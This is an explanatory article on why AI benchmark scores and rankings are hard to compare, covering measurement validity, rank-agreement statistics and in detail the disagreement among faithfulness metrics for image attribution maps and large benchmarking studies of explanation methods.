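# Why benchmark metrics for AI capability, safety and explanation are hard to compare, and why no single metric serves every purpose

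## What a benchmark score is, and when two scores can be compared

A benchmark in artificial intelligence (AI) is a standard test made up of a fixed set of tasks or data, a rule for turning a system's answers into a number, and a procedure for running the test. Researchers use benchmarks to show that a new technique beats older ones, and companies publish scores when they release a model.

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces computing benchmarks to the 1960s, when buyers ran the same program on rival computers to decide which one to purchase. In the mid-1980s, IBM and the US defence research agency DARPA brought a similar idea to speech recognition and machine translation. Competitors received the same public training data, worked on the same task and submitted their entries to a referee. Those tasks were narrow, but researchers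 now also want to rank explanations of a model by how faithful they are, and models by how safe they are. Two careful teams can produce different rankings for qualities like these.

Suppose a consumer magazine compares eight vacuum cleaners. The testers spread a weighed amount of sand on three carpets, push each machine over it five times and weigh what it picked up. The vacuum cleaners are the *methods*, the things the test ranks. The sandy carpets are the *dataset*. The share of sand a machine picks up is the *metric*, a rule that turns a method's output into a number. The carpets, the metric and the testing instructions together make up the *benchmark*, and the order from best to worst is the *ranking*. A rival magazine might test with dog hair on a wooden floor and rank a different machine first, and neither magazine would be wrong.

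In AI the methods may be models, techniques for explaining models, or attacks on a model's safeguards. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) analyzes GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, in a similar way. The phenomenon of interest is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Researchers use exact match as a *proxy metric* because they cannot measure reasoning directly.

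The definition of a benchmark score includes the instructions because they can change how models rank even when the data and metric stay the same. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared some of their rankings with those of HELM, an earlier *benchmarking study* (a study that runs many methods under many metrics or datasets with one procedure). On a scale where 1 means the same ranking, agreement averaged 0.74 on ten benchmarks but only 0.25 on four others, where models had to write out a label in free text. Desai and colleagues suspect that the prompts caused the lower agreement, since HELM's contained worked examples and theirs did not. The comparison is coarse because only three models appeared in both studies.

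### What the number stands for

Statisticians distinguish the *estimand*, the quantity one wants to know, from the *estimate*, the number measured to approximate it. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an imaginary clinical trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard one. These percentages are estimates, measured on the patients in the trial. A doctor who calls the new treatment better is making a claim about future patients, whose survival rate is the estimand.

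Now suppose the researchers had counted survival after two years for the new treatment and after three years for the old one. Both figures could be accurate, and a larger trial would make them more precise, but comparing them still wouldn't show which treatment was better. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published comparisons of attacks on AI models often contain this kind of mismatch, and they state a formal condition for avoiding it.

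A single score on a single benchmark can also be an estimate of either of two quantities. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a guide to the statistics of AI evaluation. The announcement, *New Report*, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", performance on exactly the questions in the test, from "generalized accuracy", performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalized accuracy is more uncertain, because a different set of questions might have favored a different model. Two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, so whether one is better depends on which accuracy the reader has in mind.

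*Reliability* is whether repeating a measurement gives the same number, and *validity* is whether the measurement captures what it claims to. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too much is reliable but not valid. Its owner can find the error by putting a known weight on it. A known correct answer that can be used to check the metric itself is called *ground truth*. Benchmarks seldom have ground truth. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts them with rulers and scales because they measure abstract qualities indirectly, with no definite metric to fall back on. Fixing leaked test questions and wrong answer keys, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) classes as reliability problems, does not guarantee that a mathematics benchmark measures mathematical reasoning.

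### The argument against trusting a ranking

The case for distrust has four steps.

1. Researchers have many metrics for one vaguely defined quality.
2. The people who propose a method or publish a ranking choose among those metrics, or tune their settings.
3. The resulting ranking does not hold under other metrics, datasets or settings. In other words, *ranking transfer* is poor.
4. A benchmarking study fixes the procedure for everyone, but it does not settle what the score is for.

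Many benchmarks lack an agreed definition of what they measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about four in ten benchmarks had an uncontested definition. Desai and colleagues found that benchmarks for the same capability, such as reasoning, mostly ranked models alike, but benchmarks for the same safety concept often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, correlations between benchmarks were frequently close to zero or negative. "Bias" may cover several separate things, so Desai and colleagues do not conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made.

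In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) observe that language and vision researchers mostly share a few accepted benchmarks, whereas researchers in recommender systems and reinforcement learning have more freedom to pick their own tasks and criteria. They call the second situation "rigging the lottery" and add that it may happen inadvertently.

A ranking may transfer well between similar settings but poorly between very different ones. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) compared eight techniques that score each part of an image for its influence on a model's output. Their ranking could change with the model, the dataset or the test protocol, but it was very stable across successive snapshots of one model in training.

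Shared procedures make scores easier to compare. In July 2026 NIST announced a programme that, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, provides common data, metrics and scoring, and keeps the test data away from developers. Developers therefore cannot pick a flattering metric or train on the questions. A hospital that wants to buy a model still has to check whether the metric measures what it needs. NIST wrote in a draft on AI measurement that it does not believe one meaningful metric for all of AI is possible. Averaging several metrics still requires someone to choose the weights, and theorems from voting theory show that no rule for combining rankings meets every reasonable demand at once.

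### What free choice is worth

A manufacturer who picks the metric after seeing the results can often truthfully advertise a machine as a test winner even if it is no better than its rivals. If the eight vacuum cleaners are equally good and ten metrics rank them independently and at random, a given machine has a 7/8 chance of missing first place on any one metric. It misses on all ten with probability (7/8)^10, or about 26%, so it has about a 74% chance of coming first on at least one.

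Real metrics are correlated, as two tests that both weigh sand will mostly agree, so the chance would be lower than in this example. If the ten metrics held only as much independent information as three, it would be 1 − (7/8)^3, about 33%, and if all ten always agreed, it would be 12.5%. Trying more settings of a metric raises the chance, because each setting is another draw. *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024), which covers explanations of AI models, names the tuning of such settings as one possible reason why metrics disagree.

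Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, recomputed the ranking from a published comparison, on 18 datasets, of 13 methods for predicting the survival of cancer patients. They used nine selections of datasets, two metrics, four ways of filling in missing results and four rules of *aggregation* (ways to combine several scores into one), all options that a researcher could defend. Across the 288 possible combinations, eight methods came first at least once, and four others ranked as high as second. The remaining one, a reference method that ignores everything known about the individual patient, ranked as high as third. Ten methods also came last, or tied for last, in at least one combination.

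Nobody acting in good faith tries 288 combinations and reports the best, so Nießl and colleagues also imitated a researcher who makes one choice at a time and keeps whichever option most favours a preferred method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best rank across all 288 combinations this way, and 11 of the 13 needed at most two changes.

The ranking was still far from arbitrary. One method, which used only the patients' clinical data, came first or second in about half of all combinations. The choice of metric and datasets changed the ranking most, while the treatment of missing results usually mattered little. Fixing the metric and datasets in advance therefore removes much of the freedom to influence the ranking. The comparison was meant to be neutral, with no new method to promote. But even neutral authors have to make these choices, and readers cannot check whether they made them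 before or after seeing the results.

### How to measure agreement between rankings

*Spearman's rho* compares two rankings and runs from −1 (exactly reversed) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical). For n methods without ties, take the difference d between each method's two ranks, square it and add up the squares:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here are five methods under two metrics:

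| Method | Rank on metric 1 | Rank on metric 2 | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 0 |

The squares add up to 4, so rho = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Most readers would call that strong agreement, even though the winner has changed from A to B. If the second metric instead kept A first and reversed the order of the other four, the squares would add up to 20 and rho would be 0, with the same winner. Someone who wants to pick a single method should therefore look at the top of the list as well as at rho. Short lists can also agree by chance. Of the 120 possible orders of five methods, eight (about 7%) match a given order at least as closely as the two orders in the table match each other.

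*Kendall's W* handles any number of rankings at once. Add up each method's ranks over all m rankings. If the rankings agree, the totals lie far apart, and if they cancel out, the totals are equal. With S for the sum of squared distances of these totals from their mean,

W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

which runs from 0 to 1. In the example the totals are 3, 3, 7, 7 and 10, S is 36, and W is 0.9. That looks better than a rho of 0.8, although it describes the same two rankings. W also depends on how many rankings go in: purely random ones give 1/m on average, so 0.5 for two rankings and about 0.08 for thirteen. A W of 0.5 is unremarkable in the first case and substantial in the second.

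*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance), so 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means chance level, and a negative value means more disagreement than chance would produce. It can be calculated even when some data are missing. For the five methods above, alpha is 0.82 when disagreement is measured by squared differences between ranks. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses alpha to measure how consistently a single metric ranks explanation techniques. It recommends keeping metrics that have a high alpha and low correlations with one another, so that each is reliable and adds information the others lack.

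### Why two rankings disagree

Sometimes two scores measure different things. Desai and colleagues found that models with high scores on refusal benchmarks, which reward a model for declining harmful requests, tend to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which penalise it for declining harmless ones. Both can be sound measurements. More data will not make the two rankings agree, so a user has to decide whether it is worse for a model to answer a harmful request or decline a harmless one.

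In other cases a metric measures its target badly. BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, includes questions such as which of two people is strong, given only that both go to the gym. A model may name the man because it is prejudiced, or because it reasons poorly and misses that the text doesn't give the answer. Desai and colleagues found that the ranking of models by BBQ accuracy correlates more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). They did not adjust for general ability, which raises a strong model's scores on almost every benchmark, so part of the correlation may not be specific to reasoning. Even so, a company that reports only this score, as several do, provides weak evidence about bias.

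A difference between two scores may also be noise. A model that answers 80% of 200 questions correctly has a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, if the questions represent a larger population of questions. A model that scores three points lower could easily score higher on another 200. Adding questions shrinks the margin of error but would not make BBQ's accuracy score a better measure of bias. Readers often cannot tell whether a published gap is noise, because only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

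## Explanations of image classifiers, scored by thirteen metrics on eight datasets

An image classifier sorts photographs into a fixed list of classes, such as "boat" or "horse", by giving each class a score, but it doesn't give reasons for the scores. An *attribution map* assigns every pixel a number for its influence on one class's score, and these numbers can be displayed as a heatmap over the photograph. If the heatmap for "boat" is brightest on the water rather than on the boat, a developer learns that the classifier may fail on a boat in a dry dock.

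There are many ways to compute such a map. Gradient methods calculate how much the score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Perturbation methods, such as LIME, hide random parts of the image and fit a simple model to the resulting scores. Grad-CAM and similar methods use the network's last convolutional layer, which represents the image as a coarse grid, and enlarge the result to full size. These methods often produce different maps for the same photograph and prediction.

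Nobody has the correct map to compare saliency maps with. A person can outline the boat in a photo, but if the classifier relied on the water, the map that highlights the water is the accurate one. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019) tried building artificial images and models simple enough for the true map to be known, but gave up because the results did not resemble those from more complex models. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, most of which change the image and measure how the model's output changes.

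### Four metrics that change the image

*Deletion* is the best known. It removes pixels in the order of importance given by the map and averages the model's output along the way:

Deletion = (1/L) × (m₁ + m₂ + … + m_L)

Here m_k is the output for the predicted class after the k most important pixels are removed, and L is the number of removals. If the map ranks the pixels correctly, the output falls quickly, so a low score is good. A variant removes the *least* important pixels first. The output should then stay high, so a high score is good.

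*Insertion* does the reverse. It starts with a blank image and adds the original pixels back, usually the most important first, and the output should rise quickly.

Deletion and Insertion use only the order of the pixels. *Sensitivity-n* also tests the numbers. It picks a random set S of n pixels, adds up their attributions e_i, and compares the total with the drop in output when those pixels disappear. After repeating this for many sets (usually 100), it calculates the Pearson correlation r between totals and drops:

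Sensitivity-n = r( sum of e_i over S, m(x) − m(x without S) )

A correlation of 1 means that the map's totals rise and fall exactly in line with the drops.

*Infidelity* allows any kind of change to the image, such as added noise or a missing square. It measures how far the map's prediction is from the real change in output:

Infidelity = average of (β × I·e − [m(x) − m(x − I)])²

I is the change subtracted from the image, and I·e is the sum of each pixel's change times its attribution. The factor β rescales the map because methods use different units. A lower score is better.

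All four leave open what should replace a removed pixel, since an image can't have gaps. The average color of the dataset is a common choice, but a pixel that already had roughly that color keeps its information. Random colors destroy the information but add speckle that real photographs don't contain. Blurring looks more natural but can leave shapes recognizable.

### A model with three inputs

A very small model shows how these metrics can disagree when nothing has gone wrong. Let

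f = 3 × max(x1, x2) + x3

and let all three inputs be 1, so that the output is 4. Removing an input means setting it to 0. Inputs 1 and 2 back each other up: either one alone is enough to contribute the 3.

Map A scores each input by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be added. Inputs 1, 2 and 3 score 1.5, 1.5 and 1, so the removal order is 1, 2, 3, with ties broken in favor of input 1. Map B scores each input by how much the output drops when that input alone is removed. The scores are 0, 0 and 1, so the removal order is 3, 1, 2.

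| Inputs removed | Output, map A (1, 2, 3) | Output, map B (3, 1, 2) | Deletion, map A | Deletion, map B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1.67 | 2 |

Lower is better, so map B scores better if the test stops after one removal, and map A does if it stops after two or three. The ranking in the least-important-first variant reverses at the same point.

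Sensitivity-n gives an even sharper reversal. With n = 1, the drops are 0, 0 and 1, and their correlation is 1 with map B and −1 with map A. With n = 2, removing inputs 1 and 2 together causes a drop of 3, and removing either of the other two pairs causes a drop of 1. Map A's totals for these pairs are 3, 2.5 and 2.5, so its correlation is now 1. Map B's totals are 0, 1 and 1, so its correlation is −1.

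Which map scores better on Infidelity depends on which changes the tester draws. If each change removes one input, map A scores 1.5 and map B scores a perfect 0 (leaving out the factor β). If the tester draws equally from all seven possible groups of inputs, map A scores about 1.3 and map B about 2.6.

Both maps are accurate. Map A describes how to divide the credit for an output of 4, and map B describes what happens if one input is lost. Someone who hasn't decided which they want to know can make either map win by changing L or n. Photographs contain a lot of this kind of redundancy, since losing one pixel removes little information while its neighbors remain.

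### The first warnings

Tomsett and colleagues were the first to check systematically whether such metrics agree. They trained one network on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny color photographs in ten classes, and compared four attribution methods and an edge detector. The edge detector is a useful baseline because it traces outlines without using the network, so its maps look plausible but explain nothing about the model.

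Tomsett and colleagues scored the maps with a form of Deletion in both removal orders, and with a correlation metric that changes one pixel at a time. They replaced pixels with either the dataset average or random colors. Earlier papers had made different choices, mostly without explanation, and Tomsett and colleagues found that these choices could change the measured quality considerably. The metrics also did not seem to measure the same thing and could be unreliable from image to image, so a ranking of methods based on them could be untrustworthy.

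This test was deliberately narrow, using one network and one dataset. It remained unclear whether the problem was more general until Arne Gevaert and colleagues published a much larger comparison, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*.

### Thirteen metrics, eight datasets

The 2022 version of the study covers 14 attribution methods, 13 metrics and eight datasets. The 2024 version, published in the journal *Machine Learning*, adds a fourteenth metric. Its tables list 17 methods, although the text still gives 14. The datasets range from MNIST (small grey images of handwritten digits) through CIFAR-10 to ImageNet (full-size photographs of a thousand kinds of object). For each dataset, Gevaert and colleagues used 256 images that the model classified correctly.

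The thirteen metrics are the four above and several relatives:

| Metric | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Deletion (two orders) | Output as pixels disappear |
| Insertion (two orders) | Output as pixels return |
| IROF (two orders) | Deletion with whole image regions instead of pixels |
| Minimal Subset Deletion and Insertion | How many pixels must disappear or return before the predicted class changes |
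| Sensitivity-n | Match between attributions and drops for random sets of pixels |
| Seg-Sensitivity-n | The same for random sets of regions |
| Infidelity | Error in the predicted change of output |
| Max-Sensitivity | How much the map itself changes when the image changes slightly |
| Impact Coverage | Overlap with a patch that is known to have fooled the model |

Unlike the other metrics, Max-Sensitivity measures stability rather than correctness. A method that returned the same map for every image would get a perfect score.

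Gevaert and colleagues also compared every method with a random baseline that gives each pixel a random number. Any useful explanation should beat this baseline, and on MNIST, which has images of digits, most methods did so on nearly all metrics. On FashionMNIST, which has small grey images of clothes, several methods did much worse, including the Grad-CAM family and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Good results on MNIST therefore did not guarantee good results on FashionMNIST, even though the two datasets have the same image size and the study used the same type of network for both.

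On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the three datasets of full-size photographs, the methods split into two groups. Grad-CAM, LIME and similar methods produce coarse maps that highlight whole regions. DeepLIFT, DeepSHAP and Expected Gradients produce fine maps that pick out individual pixels. Each group beat the other on some metrics. Gevaert and colleagues hypothesize that coarse and fine maps may need different kinds of evaluation.

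Most pairs of different metrics had low correlations. For each method, the study correlated the scores that two metrics gave to its maps of different images, then averaged the correlations over the methods. A low value means that the two metrics differ on which images a method explains well, but they could still rank the same method best on average. The split between coarse and fine maps is better evidence that the choice of metric changes the ranking of methods, because there the metrics give higher scores to different methods.

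### The same two methods on digits and photographs

DeepLIFT compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image, such as a blank one, and traces the difference back to the pixels. DeepSHAP does this for many reference images and averages the results, which approximates Shapley values. DeepSHAP has the stronger theoretical justification but takes much more computation. A developer would like to know whether the extra computation produces a better map.

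The ranking of DeepSHAP and DeepLIFT changed from one dataset to another, although the metrics mostly agreed with one another on each dataset. On ImageNet, DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on roughly 60–80% of images for most metrics. On CIFAR-10, the difference was much smaller. On MNIST, DeepLIFT won on a majority of images for almost all metrics.

The study doesn't show whether the images or the models caused the reversal, because the MNIST classifier was a small network and the ImageNet one was a much deeper ResNet. Later benchmarking studies, including Meta-Rank and LATEC, varied the models as well. Whichever caused the reversal, a result on MNIST is weak evidence for a developer who works with photographs.

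Some published claims rest on that kind of evidence. The *parameter randomization test*, which the 2024 version adds, replaces a model's trained parameters with random ones and checks whether the map changes. If it hardly changes, the map can't contain much information about the trained model. XRAI's developers had reported that their method, which scores image regions, passed the test, but they had tested it only on MNIST. Gevaert and colleagues confirmed the pass on MNIST and found that XRAI failed on other datasets. Results were more consistent for the methods in the paper that introduced the test. Those that had failed there also failed on all eight datasets, and those that had passed there passed again.

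### Where the scores agree

Tomsett and colleagues had found that the way of replacing pixels can matter a great deal. Gevaert and colleagues tested three replacements and found more agreement than that would suggest. These are the correlations on ImageNet between versions of the same metric:

| Metric | Average vs blur | Average vs random | Blur vs random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion, most important first | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
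| Deletion, least important first | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Insertion, most important first | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Insertion, least important first | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| IROF, most important first | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| IROF, least important first | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Minimal Subset Deletion | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.70 |
| Minimal Subset Insertion | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.60 |

Of the 24 correlations, 19 lie between 0.69 and 0.92. The other five, from 0.54 to 0.62, all involve random colors and one of the insertion metrics. This is probably because Insertion begins with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so with random colors the model's input is mostly speckle for much of the test.

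Results on the other datasets were similar. Gevaert and colleagues conclude that it is better to pick one sensible replacement in advance than to run every metric with all three. The two removal orders of a metric were also largely redundant, so a tester can drop one. A large share of the metrics and settings are therefore near-duplicates.

Metrics tend to agree more within a family than between families. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) compares eight attribution methods for vision-language models, which answer questions about images, under two versions of Insertion and two of Deletion. On the questions in one dataset that the model answered correctly, all four scores ranked the same method first and the same two methods last. The rank correlations between the four orders range from 0.76 to 0.98. The scores agreed less about the middle ranks, where attention rollout came third under one score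 and sixth under two others. The top-ranked method was the paper's own, and because all four scores come from the same family, their agreement is little evidence of how it would do on a metric from another family, such as Infidelity.

### A procedure for choosing metrics

Since no method won everywhere, Gevaert and colleagues recommend running a new benchmark for each use and set out how to do it.

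1. Choose a baseline, such as random maps or an edge detector.
2. Choose the metrics. If the use doesn't settle the choice, test many metrics on a few images and keep those with a high Krippendorff's alpha and little overlap.
3. Run the parameter randomization test and discard the methods that fail.
4. Score the remaining methods on a larger set of images.
5. Test which methods beat the baseline by a statistically significant margin.
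6. Compare the best few in pairs and count how often one beats the other, taking computing cost into account.

In the ImageNet test, a pilot with 64 images removed every metric with an alpha below 0.3. Deletion and IROF were strongly correlated, so only IROF was kept. Four methods reached the final comparison. DeepSHAP beat DeepLIFT on most metrics. Grad-CAM and KernelSHAP, a perturbation method, mostly did not differ significantly, so KernelSHAP was dropped because it needs more computation. DeepSHAP scored better than Grad-CAM on some metrics and worse on others. The suggested solution is to show users both maps, or only Grad-CAM's if computing time is short.

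The procedure usefully removes weak methods and redundant metrics, but step 2 selects for reliability, which does not guarantee validity. For example, Impact Coverage places a specially designed patch on the image to change the model's prediction, then checks whether the map highlights the patch. This comes close to ground truth, since the patch did cause the change, and the metric had the highest alpha of those that measure correctness. But such patches have strong contrasts, so a method that only highlights contrast would score well too. The metric may also favor coarse maps, because a full score requires highlighting the whole patch even if only a few of its pixels changed the prediction.

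Researchers also have some freedom in setting the thresholds. In the main study, a method failed the randomization test if its maps before and after randomization had a correlation above 0.2. In the ImageNet example, the limit was 0.05. Neither value is unreasonable, but the choice can determine which methods remain in the comparison.

### Should the model be retrained?

A more basic objection to Deletion and similar metrics is that a photograph with hundreds of grey dots in it is unlike anything the classifier was trained on. If the output drops sharply, the model may have lost important information, or it may just be responding unpredictably to an unfamiliar image.

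*ROAR*, short for "remove and retrain", is meant to separate the two. It removes the most important pixels from every training image, trains a new model with the same architecture on the altered images, and measures its accuracy. Because the new model was trained on images with grey dots, the dots should no longer lower its accuracy just by being unfamiliar. If accuracy still drops a lot, the missing pixels must have carried information that the model could not get from the remaining ones.

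Gevaert and colleagues left ROAR out because they think it measures which pixels are informative in the data, while an attribution map is supposed to show which pixels one particular model used. Suppose a classifier recognizes cats only by their ears, and a map correctly highlights the ears. ROAR removes the ears and trains a new model, which learns to recognize cats by their whiskers and is just as accurate. The map therefore gets a bad score, even though it described the original model perfectly.

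They also doubt that retraining solves the original problem. If the removed area has the shape of a cat's ears, the new model can learn to recognize the grey shape. Tomsett and colleagues set ROAR aside for more practical reasons. It requires training many models from scratch, and it can only score a method as a whole, not the map of a single image.

The argument about cats' ears is convincing for anyone who wants to explain an existing model, but the strange images are still a problem for Deletion. Gevaert and colleagues limit this problem by removing at most 15% of pixels, and they acknowledge that the exact effect on the scores is unclear. A researcher who wants to know which parts of an X-ray contain information about a disease, whatever model is used, might prefer ROAR.

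*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to meet both concerns, though for language models. It calls an attribution faithful only if the attribution predicts, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone changes the input, and if the model was trained on changes of that kind. The model that makes the predictions is then also the one that is used to altered inputs. But this has to be planned before training. Most of the image classifiers that people want to explain today were never trained on images with missing pixels, so they would fail the second condition regardless of the attribution map.

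### New proposals in 2025 and 2026

The comparison by Gevaert and colleagues used networks that are now old, and it predates many current attribution methods. Researchers still choose the metrics for evaluating their own methods. *H-Sets* (2026) introduces a method that scores groups of pixels and evaluates it with two metrics, one based on removing pixels and one similar to Sensitivity-n. It reports that the method beats all five competitors on the second metric across datasets and networks. *Learn to Rank* (2026), which introduces a method that learns an importance ranking, takes more precautions. It averages its scores over black, average-color and blurred replacements, and adds metrics to show that the results are not a by-product of what the method was trained to optimize.

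That precaution is needed because some metrics favour a particular method by construction. *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth* (Rawal, Fu and colleagues, 2025) points out that this is true of any metric that artificially changes the input and measures how well the attributions predict the output. A method that searches for the attributions with the best score on such a metric will come first by definition. For one choice of artificial changes this method is essentially LIME, and for another it is SHAP, the family that includes DeepSHAP and KernelSHAP. A benchmark that uses such a metric may therefore reveal only which method shares the benchmark's assumptions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes a simpler case, in which papers check whether the attributions add up to the total change in output. Methods designed to have this property pass trivially.

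Rawal and colleagues propose three principles for a good metric. It should let explanations differ between inputs, let them differ between models, and not depend on how the model behaves on unrealistic inputs. They argue that metrics that compare an explanation with a fixed "correct" answer violate the first two principles, and that metrics like Deletion violate the third.

Their own metric, AXE, works with tables of data rather than images. For a loan applicant, it takes the few features the explanation ranks as most important, such as income and age, and finds the real applicants in the dataset who are most similar in those features alone. If the model made the same decision for most of them as for the original applicant, the explanation has identified features that predict the model's behavior. AXE repeats this for every applicant and reports the share whose decision matches the majority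 decision among their similar applicants.

They tested AXE on a case where the right answer is known. Earlier researchers had built models that base their decisions on gender or race but behave differently on artificial inputs, so that LIME or SHAP would identify a harmless feature instead. A good metric should give a higher score to an explanation that identifies the protected feature. AXE did so in all ten tests. A metric that gives higher scores when changing the important features has a large effect failed in three of the ten, and one that gives higher scores when changing the unimportant features has a small effect failed in seven. Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, report the same results in a follow-up about models that make similar predictions for different reasons.

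This test has something close to ground truth, which makes it stronger evidence than a correlation between two proxy metrics. It also suits AXE unusually well, because the trick works only on artificial inputs and AXE never uses any. AXE would have more difficulty when only unrealistic inputs can tell two explanations apart. Suppose that in some dataset every nurse is a woman and everyone else is a man, and a model bases its predictions on gender. An explanation that cites the job would get the same AXE score as one that cites gender, because both pick out the same people. Telling them apart would require testing the model on a male nurse, an unrealistic input that the third principle rules out. Excluding such inputs protects AXE from the trick, but it also removes Deletion's ability to distinguish explanations like these.

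*Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) argues that an altered image can produce the right output through the wrong internal route, so it also checks whether the network's internal activity on the altered image resembles that on the original. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) examines remote-sensing images, in which a single kind of land cover can fill most of the picture. Metrics that rely on removing pixels work poorly on such images. Removing a few pixels of forest from a picture full of forest changes very little, so the metric has almost nothing to measure, however good the explanation map is.

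Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, doubt that better metrics will end the disagreement. They compare Infidelity with two metrics common in language research. *Comprehensiveness* measures how much the output drops when the important features are removed, and *sufficiency* measures how much it drops when only those features are kept. They prove that any two of the three can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

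The model with three inputs shows this for comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Suppose one explanation includes only input 1 and another includes only input 3. Removing input 1 doesn't change the output, while removing input 3 lowers it by 1, so the second explanation does better on comprehensiveness. Keeping only input 1 gives an output of 3, while keeping only input 3 gives 1, so the first explanation does better on sufficiency.

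Shanklin and colleagues see such metrics as different ways to make precise the vague requirement that an explanation should "accurately represent the model's behavior". Each metric specifies which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result for each comparison, and how to combine the results. The reasons for these choices have to come from the situation in which someone will use the explanation.

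Their example is credit. A US lender that rejects a loan application must tell the applicant the principal reasons, and one bank has proposed selecting them with a variant of Shapley values. Shanklin and colleagues work out which metric this procedure implicitly uses. They find that the form of the notice and the purpose of the law justify some of its choices but do not settle others. For instance, an applicant who wants to know what to change before reapplying may need a different list of reasons from one who suspects discrimination.

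## Large benchmarking studies of explanation methods

If the researchers who propose an explanation method also choose how to score it, one remedy is for someone else to test many methods on many metrics with one procedure. This is a big job because there are so many metrics. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) found 362 publications that introduce or use metrics for evaluating explanations automatically, and sorted the metrics into 41 groups by how they work. The vocabulary also varies. Some papers call a method "stable" if it gives similar maps for similar images, while others call it "robust" or "continuous".

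Many researchers use no metric. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) covers papers on explainable AI from 2014 to 2020. In 33% of them, the only evaluation was anecdotal, usually a few examples that look convincing. Another 58% included a quantitative evaluation. The share with only anecdotal evidence fell over that period, while the share with a user study stayed at about 20%. Examples are weak evidence because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, an odd-looking heatmap may accurately show a flaw in the model.

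*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found evidence from tests with people in 0.7% of papers, a much lower share than in the 2022 review. Its percentage is out of all the papers returned by a broad search for "explainable AI" and similar terms. That collection is much larger and looser than the review's, so both figures can be right.

### Rankings across models, datasets and removal orders

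Jiarui Duan and colleagues built a benchmark called Meta-Rank to check whether a ranking of explanation methods stays the same when the setting changes. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* lists 15 earlier papers. Five of them tested only on ImageNet with a single network, and only three looked at consistency.

Meta-Rank covers eight attribution methods, six convolutional networks and four datasets (satellite images, food, scenes and ImageNet). It scores the methods with Deletion in both removal orders, based on the network's accuracy. Not every network appears with every dataset, so there are 26 test cases rather than the possible 48. To measure ranking transfer, Duan and colleagues took three networks on three datasets and changed one thing at a time:

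| What changes | Comparisons | Spearman's rho above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 18 | 2 |
| Dataset | 18 | 5 |
| Removal order | 9 | 0 |

Both strong correlations between networks involve the same two networks on the food photographs. Some methods' rankings change a lot with the network or dataset. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network layer by layer, came last on ImageNet with one network and did much better with two others. Guided Backpropagation, a gradient method, did very well on ImageNet with a VGG-19 network but came third from last on the food photographs with the same type of network.

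The threshold of 0.8 is strict for eight methods, because rho falls to 0.76 if one method drops from first to fifth and the others keep their order. Duan and colleagues show the individual correlations only as three color bands, the lowest of which covers everything below 0.6. The table therefore shows that near-identical rankings are rare, but not how low the remaining correlations are.

The result for removal order seems to contradict Gevaert and colleagues, who found the two orders largely redundant. But they compared scores across images for one method at a time, whereas Meta-Rank compares rankings of the methods. They also removed at most 15% of the pixels, while Meta-Rank removes most of the image. Dropping one of the orders is therefore risky when the goal is to rank methods.

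Rankings did hold across checkpoints, which are snapshots of one network during training. In an example from Duan and colleagues, a network trained on satellite images, the ranking after 200 rounds of training differed by a single change from the rankings after 100 and 150 rounds, and only slightly more from the one after 50. A developer who trains a model a little longer probably doesn't need to repeat the whole comparison. But rankings transfer most easily between checkpoints, because a network changes less and less as training converges.

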